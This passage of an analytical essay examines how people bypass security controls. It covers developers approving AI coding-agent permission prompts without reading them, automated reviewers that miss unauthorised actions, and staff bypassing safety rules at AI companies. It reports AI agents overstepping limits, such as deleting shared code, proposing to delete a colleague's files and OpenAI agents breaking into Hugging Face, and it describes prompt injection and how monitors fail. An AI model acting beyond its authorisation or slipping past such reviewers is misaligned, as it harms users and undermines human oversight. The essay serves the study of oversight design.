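Software engineers also work around security controls, although many of them understand the risks better than other staff. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studied a software company that scanned its engineers' code for passwords and access keys. When the scanner found one, it stopped the engineer from saving the code to the company's shared store. The engineer could remove the password or key, abandon the change or override the warning. Over a year, engineers overrode 51.4 per cent of about 142,000 warnings.

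Many of these overrides were probably justified. Of 113 engineers who had recently overridden a warning, half said the flagged text wasn't a real password or that they hadn't added it. But 16 said the password was real and they didn't intend to remove it, and some engineers gave deadlines as a reason for delay. Removing a password took an average of 6.6 attempts to save the code, compared with 2.6 for a one-time override.

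In *‘False negative - that one is going to kill you’* (2024), Ami, Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners about tools that check code for security flaws. One recalled "extreme pressure" to get past the checks because the security team would not otherwise approve the software. Engineers may also avoid working out the exact permissions a program needs by giving it more access than necessary. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found excess permissions in 47.7 per cent of 789 cloud applications, though that figure doesn't distinguish deliberate shortcuts from oversights.

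### What a permission prompt protects against

An AI coding agent writes code and runs commands on a developer's behalf. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve the agent's next action before it runs.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the widely used coding agent Claude Code, describes four dangers of such agents in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An overeager agent may do more than the user wanted, such as using a password it found. An agent may also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared system as a test copy. An attacker can hide instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent could also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it had not yet seen this in practice. In one incident at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of code from a shared server, which a developer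 could have prevented by reading the approval prompt carefully.

But prompts also interrupt the work that the agent is supposed to speed up. Claude Code originally required approval for every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but acknowledges that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away. One of 18 interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Even at 200 prompts a day, a developer who spent 15 seconds on each would lose 50 minutes.

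Reading carefully doesn't always help, because approval prompts often show a command without showing what it will do. A short command might run a long script whose contents don't appear in the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31, the user had approved an action from a prompt that was hard to interpret. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. More care might have prevented some of the bad approvals, but where the prompt left out necessary information, the developer needed a prompt that included it.

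### How developers respond

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about prompts, 47.7 per cent said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything.

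Many developers who carefully review an AI agent's code still approve some types of agent action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

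Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The finding suggests that warning developers about incidents may not be enough to make them read prompts, though it doesn't show that awareness makes them careless.

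Approving a prompt without reading it resembles scanning a copy of a patient's wristband. In both cases, the system records a check that provides little protection. Whether approving unread prompts counts as a workaround depends on whether anyone requires the developer to read them. A developer who turns the prompts off for a personal project is using an option the product offers. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, "hated babysitting approval prompts", but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permission checks. An engineer there who knowingly skipped them would have been working around a control.

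### What the approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned prompts off or told the tool to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

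Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests. But we would also expect a high approval rate if most commands are safe. If three in every 100 commands are unwanted, a developer who reads every prompt and rejects only those three has the same 97 per cent approval rate as one who reads nothing and rejects three at random.

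The comparison with plans has a similar problem. A plan for a large task gives the developer many things to disagree with, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a revision. The 39 per cent figure shows that users are willing to push back, but not how many commands they should have rejected.

The figures on turning prompts off are better evidence that people find them burdensome, because they record what users did, unlike most of the evidence on office workarounds. However, the 62 per cent includes anyone who turned prompts off even once, and some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where mistakes could do little damage. People may also turn prompts off because they have come to trust the agent. The Decoder reports that, in earlier Anthropic research, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more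 autonomy.

Developers may click through prompts out of fatigue rather than the deliberate refusal that the compliance budget describes. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A tool that learned from a tired developer's clicks might stop requesting approval for actions the developer would have wanted to check.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

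To measure attention directly, researchers need to know which commands people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

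The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, an AI model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught six, which is enough to work out the rest of the table:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
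|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the automated reviewer had both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone.

A second check adds most protection when it catches mistakes that the first one misses, but the testers rarely caught the commands that the reviewer wrongly allowed. They rejected 137 of the 937 commands it blocked (15 per cent) but only six of the 116 it allowed (5 per cent). If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, we would expect them to have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the reviewer to recognise.

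This result doesn't depend on how rare dangerous commands usually are, so it is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97 per cent approval rate. How well it applies to developers at work is still uncertain. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The detection rate among developers working on their own systems could therefore be well above 13.6 per cent. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was watching.

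Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. The developers chose their own approval method, so those who used automated review may have had different habits or safer tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so they don't measure how often harm occurred across all sessions.

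### Do people tire of prompts?

The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's performance did not change over the session. Approval fatigue would explain the testers' decline, and it is consistent with Salerno and colleagues' finding that a third of developers said they had become less careful over time.

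But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these percentages compare different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading them may reach the fiftieth sooner than careful ones. Some of the fall could therefore reflect who got that far rather than declining attention. Longer sessions may also have involved harder tasks or more complicated commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

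A better test would assign each tester to see the command at either the fifth or sixtieth prompt, and keep everyone working past the sixtieth. If the two groups did similar tasks, a lower detection rate at the sixtieth prompt would be good evidence of fatigue.

People can do much better than 13.6 per cent in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions over an imaginary day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven actions.

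Several differences could explain the higher figure. The participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. They also saw unwanted actions often, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in what may have been a long series of harmless ones. However, the unwanted actions in Yan's experiment were milder, which should have made people more willing to allow them.

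Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful. In a second group, an automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the group asked about every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as never letting the assistant spend money. They mostly chose to have it ask each time, and they blocked only 40 per cent. The last comparison is less reliable because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the third group. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day.

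### Replacing prompts with automated review

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

As Anthropic first described the system, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without review. For most other actions, a quick check looks for possible danger, and a slower one examines anything flagged. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

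Vorwerck reports that with automated review, Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, uses automated review for most work but checks each action by hand when changing systems that customers depend on. This saves the engineer's attention for the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. Anthropic published this account to promote the feature, so the customer experiences it describes may not be typical.

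Automated review takes most of the decisions away from the developer, whereas clinicians still had to use the hospital badge readers. Fewer harmful commands may run because the reviewer stops them, so a drop doesn't show that people comply more when a control is easier. To test that, researchers would have to compare how carefully developers read the few prompts that remain. They could also check whether fewer developers now turn off all protection.

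Automated review could also lead people to give agents more work, and so more chances to do harm. In the experiment, people let through 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands and the automated reviewer let through 11 per cent. At those rates, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under automated review for the same number to get through. Anthropic says that teams using automated review complete about 25 per cent more code changes, a far smaller increase, but completed changes are only a rough measure of how many risky actions an agent attempts.

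### What automated review misses

Anthropic designed both the experiment and the automated reviewer, and it benefits commercially if manual approval looks ineffective, because automated review lets developers leave its agent working for longer. But it also reported that in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17 per cent, or about nine. Anthropic concluded that the reviewer should not replace careful human review for high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised developers to check important changes to such systems themselves.

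The company also commissioned a test of prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models with automated review on, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against its latest models without it. The models themselves resisted almost all the attacks, so the test barely measures how much the reviewer added.

An independent test found a much larger weakness. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave software tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded each action that went beyond what the user had authorised and whether the product's own reviewer allowed it:

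| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from an experiment but didn't say whose files it could delete. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer allowed it. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke a limit that didn't appear in the user's request or in anything the agent had read.

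This helps explain why Claude Code's reviewer missed 54 per cent of these actions but only 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A command that destroys a database looks dangerous to almost anyone, but deleting a colleague's old files looks like ordinary tidying unless it is clear whose files the user meant. The user knows this and could catch the mistake by reading the prompt, if it shows who owns the files. The 54 per cent figure is imprecise. When Yang and colleagues gave the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer twice more, it allowed ten and then 16.

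The reviewers can also block authorised work by mistake, which brings back some of the burden they are supposed to remove. In Anthropic's earlier test, its reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 37 per cent in the independent test comes from tasks that were ambiguous by design, so developers should see far fewer blocks in routine work. They may see more when a task involves shared systems, where they most need the reviewer to be accurate.

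Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not reduce the number of unauthorised actions that Codex and Qwen Code allowed. Telling the reviewers which files or systems the agent could change helped much more. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating these limits, the reviewers allowed between 8 and 26 per cent of the 143 unauthorised actions and blocked less of the authorised work. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions.

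The researchers took those limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they knew what to write. A developer would have to think of the limits before starting, including ones that seem too obvious to mention. This also takes effort, and a developer in a hurry may leave out the limit that would have protected a colleague's files.

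## Staff who bypass safety rules inside AI companies

Staff at companies that build AI models can do more harm than a developer who approves a bad command from a coding agent. The developer mostly endangers a project or a colleague's files, while one change to a popular model affects everyone who uses it. AI companies therefore have internal AI safety restrictions, which limit how staff may change, use, test or release models. Some are ordinary security controls that protect systems and data. Others protect the people the organisation serves, much as barcode scanning does in hospitals.

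Researchers know much less about how staff at AI companies treat safety rules than about how workers treat passwords or locked doors. The evidence consists of a few cases that journalists, users or the companies themselves made public.

### What the rules restrict

Before each conversation, a chatbot receives standing instructions called a system prompt. Editing the prompt is much quicker than retraining the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a code review process in which a colleague checks changes to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, before they take effect.

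Release boards examine a model before the public can use it. In a document for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board it set up with OpenAI in 2021. The companies defined capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff then record how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through tests in which people try to make it misbehave, and the board reviews this record. Microsoft separately reviews the product that contains the model. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, which receives a scorecard of risks and advises the company's leaders, according to the Sun Journal.

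Companies also limit what staff may read and what they may tell outsiders. These rules protect trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but they can also obstruct safety research. Fortune (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, left to work with fewer constraints after the company increasingly restricted what he could publish. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a protest by current and former staff, who said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Resigning and protesting are not workarounds, but Brundage did avoid the publishing restrictions by giving up the work they applied to, as did the office staff who stopped answering email from home because of a burdensome rule.

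Finally, companies can log how staff and AI systems use models internally. Logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, though they don't stop anyone from breaking the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside research organisations examine its internal records of the incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

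### Two changes to Grok

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

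By this account, the employee was trying to improve the product. But the change was a workaround only if the employee knew it needed approval, and a newcomer may not have known. Babuschkin also didn't say that approval was slow or difficult. If the system allowed one person to publish a change alone, not asking was the easiest thing to do. The explanation comes only from the employer, which had an interest in presenting the change as one person's mistake.

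Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, because the public could read the prompt and spot the problem. Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and xAI explained it nearly two days later. This time the company said someone had "circumvented" its code review process.

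xAI gave no motive. A slow review could explain why someone skipped it, but not why they wanted Grok to discuss South African politics. If the employee wanted to spread a political view, the change served a personal purpose and was not a workaround. It could also have been a prank, or a clumsy attempt at a legitimate task.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok during the episode, thought someone had hard-coded the response and made a mistake that made it appear far too often. If so, a more careful edit might have gone unnoticed. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy changes, just as studies of shadow IT include only the systems that somebody found.

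xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review. A technical check is harder to ignore than an expectation that people will ask first. But it needs an exception for emergencies, since a long review would also delay the removal of a harmful instruction. One solution would be to let the engineer on duty restore the last approved prompt immediately, while any new wording still needed review.

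### GPT-4 in India

In the best-known bypass of a release board, Microsoft reportedly tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint safety board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises the New Yorker investigation behind this account, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

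Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the New Yorker published its findings. The confirmation establishes which model Microsoft tested, but not whether the board had approved the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved. The two accounts may share sources, so they may not be independent.

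Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had put GPT-4 through the board's review. That statement and the reports could both be true if the review came after the Indian test, or if Microsoft didn't consider a limited test a release. A later review could not have protected the people who had already used the model.

Fortune (2023) describes a post on Microsoft's support forum from November 23, 2022, in which a user in India reported that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. Fortune could not verify the exchange, and its article doesn't establish that the chatbot ran on GPT-4.

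Neither account of the Indian test gives Microsoft's reason for going ahead. Microsoft may have wanted to avoid a delay, but that is a guess. The bypass differs from an employee's violation because Microsoft had no employer to punish it. OpenAI could object, but it was developing its models on Microsoft's computers, so the expected penalty in the earlier inequality was probably small for Microsoft.

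It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership didn't learn of it at the time, but also that OpenAI advised against it, so somebody there must have known. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, a board member, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

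Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. This doesn't establish that OpenAI released the other two without approval, or that Altman knew the statement was wrong. But directors can't tell whether the company is following its own rules if they receive incorrect information about approvals.

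### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

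OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, which prevents outsiders from checking the allegations. Employers often keep such details private, so its silence doesn't suggest that the allegations are false.

The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account, and each reports a different reason for dismissal. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but put nothing in writing (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

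In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. They say Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. He says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

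Wang says OpenAI's reason was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had received this access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when it was no longer needed, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as Wang's own. After accidentally opening a sensitive one, Wang told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

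The researchers have as much reason to give an innocent account as OpenAI has to defend its decision. If they knowingly broke a clear rule to help an investigation, their conduct was a non-malicious violation and possibly a workaround. If they followed the rules in force and OpenAI later judged them by stricter ones, they broke no rule. If Wang's account is correct, opening the email was an error, and the underlying fault was poor management of access rights, which also worried some of the office employees.

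The main disagreement is therefore over whether the rules were clear and whether the researchers broke them. Dated copies of the policies and the messages in question would help a lot to settle it. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

### Which cases fit the burden explanation

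The public record contains only some of the facts needed to judge whether the burden of a rule explains these cases.

| Case | Who acted | Reported motive | Fit with the burden explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee new to xAI's culture | To help | Possible, but there is no report that approval was burdensome |
| Grok, May 2025 | An employee of unknown rank | None | Poor, because burden doesn't explain the political content |
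| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft, as an organisation | None | Possible if the review would have delayed the test |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Three safety staff, according to OpenAI | The three say they were doing their jobs | Unknown, because they dispute that they broke any rule |

None of these cases has the detail that made the office accounts convincing. The newcomer who waited four months for a login could explain what the work required, how long the official route took and why colleagues helped. A comparable account of the Grok case would include how long a prompt review normally takes and whether the employee first tried to get one. The compliance budget is even harder to apply, since nobody has reported how many other safety demands these people had already met.

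### What AI companies share with offices and hospitals

Deadlines put pressure on safety work at AI companies too. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations. The executives replied that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. They were setting priorities rather than working around a rule, but their decision could teach staff that the release date matters more than the precautions.

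OpenAI had a tight schedule for releasing GPT-4o in 2024, and its leaders agreed on a fallback, according to a company representative quoted in an article carried by the Sun Journal. If safety tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests before the model was ready. A fallback makes a bad result easier to report because the company can still launch something on the planned date, though it doesn't give testers more time.

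Staff at AI companies also rely on unwritten norms. Babuschkin blamed the first Grok change on an employee who had not absorbed the company's culture, while the dismissed OpenAI researchers say they followed their workplace's norms until those norms changed. A written rule would have helped in both cases. Hospital newcomers had the opposite problem, because they learned workarounds from colleagues as correct practice.

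Some safety work requires exceptions to confidentiality, such as when an outside investigator needs information that a company normally keeps secret. The investigation can't proceed if the company bans all disclosure, but employees may be blamed later if they have to judge each disclosure themselves. The company would do better to list what the investigator may see and name someone who can quickly approve anything else, with a record of each decision.

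Unanswered reports are another similarity. If the letter is accurate, Wang's request to remove the email access got no response, like the office worker's warning about a director's files on a contractor's laptop. In offices, poor responses gave people a reason to solve problems privately. At an AI company, someone whose warning is ignored might take it outside the company, which could conflict with confidentiality rules.

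### Where the comparison breaks down

The harms that AI safety rules are meant to prevent can be rarer and much larger than those caused by sharing an office login. The risk can also build up across a company while most employees see nothing go wrong. In a hypothetical example, if each skipped review independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, an employee who skips 20 reviews has a 98 per cent chance (0.999²⁰) of seeing nothing go wrong. If 50 employees do the same, the company has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one serious incident.

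AI companies' staff may also understand the technology better than the people who write the rules. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety researchers see risks before anyone else. A researcher may therefore have good reason to think a rule misses the real danger. But a researcher can be an expert in AI models without knowing which details would help an attacker or breach a contract. The employee behind the first Grok change had worked at another leading AI company and still misjudged what the instruction would do or how users would react.

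Senior people at AI companies have more power over safety rules than a ward manager has over hospital logins. On Wall Street, senior bankers broke a record-keeping rule that outside regulators could enforce. At an AI company, the leaders may both set the release date and decide whether to accept safety advice. If an advisory group recommends a delay and the chief executive proceeds anyway, nobody has necessarily broken a rule. Stricter discipline for ordinary staff would not address the risk of leaders overriding safety advice, which is one reason to involve outside evaluators.

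Commercial pressure also changes who benefits from haste. A patient whose doctor borrows a login to treat them quickly bears some of the risk but also benefits from the speed, whereas a company that tests a model without clearance gains the time itself and leaves much of the risk to its users. The New Yorker found that the Bing users in India didn't know they were testing GPT-4.

Unlike a nurse who gives up some security to speed up care, perhaps by sharing a password, a safety researcher who breaks a rule may be trying to reduce risk. For example, a researcher may tell an evaluator more than confidentiality rules allow in order to improve the investigation. Such disclosures don't always show that staff are careless about safety, but they still carry risk because the evaluator's own systems could leak.

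### The missing studies of staff

No interview study or survey appears to have been published on how often, or why, staff at AI companies bypass internal safety rules. The New Yorker's reporters used interviews to establish particular events, so those interviews can't show how common bypassing is. Open letters record only the views of people willing to sign them.

A survey of how many AI company staff bypass safety rules would be difficult to run. Confidentiality agreements and the fear of dismissal discourage frank answers, and members of a small team are easy to identify. The unmatched count technique would help, because respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, but it needs a large sample. If these totals typically vary by about one item, a survey of 200 staff would estimate the share who had bypassed a rule only to within about 28 percentage points.

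Companies may already have records that could show whether slow reviews lead staff to skip them. xAI, for example, could compare how long prompt reviews took each week with how many changes skipped review. If more changes skipped review when reviews took longer, the burden would probably be part of the cause. If staff skipped review just as often when approval took a few minutes, making it faster would be unlikely to help.
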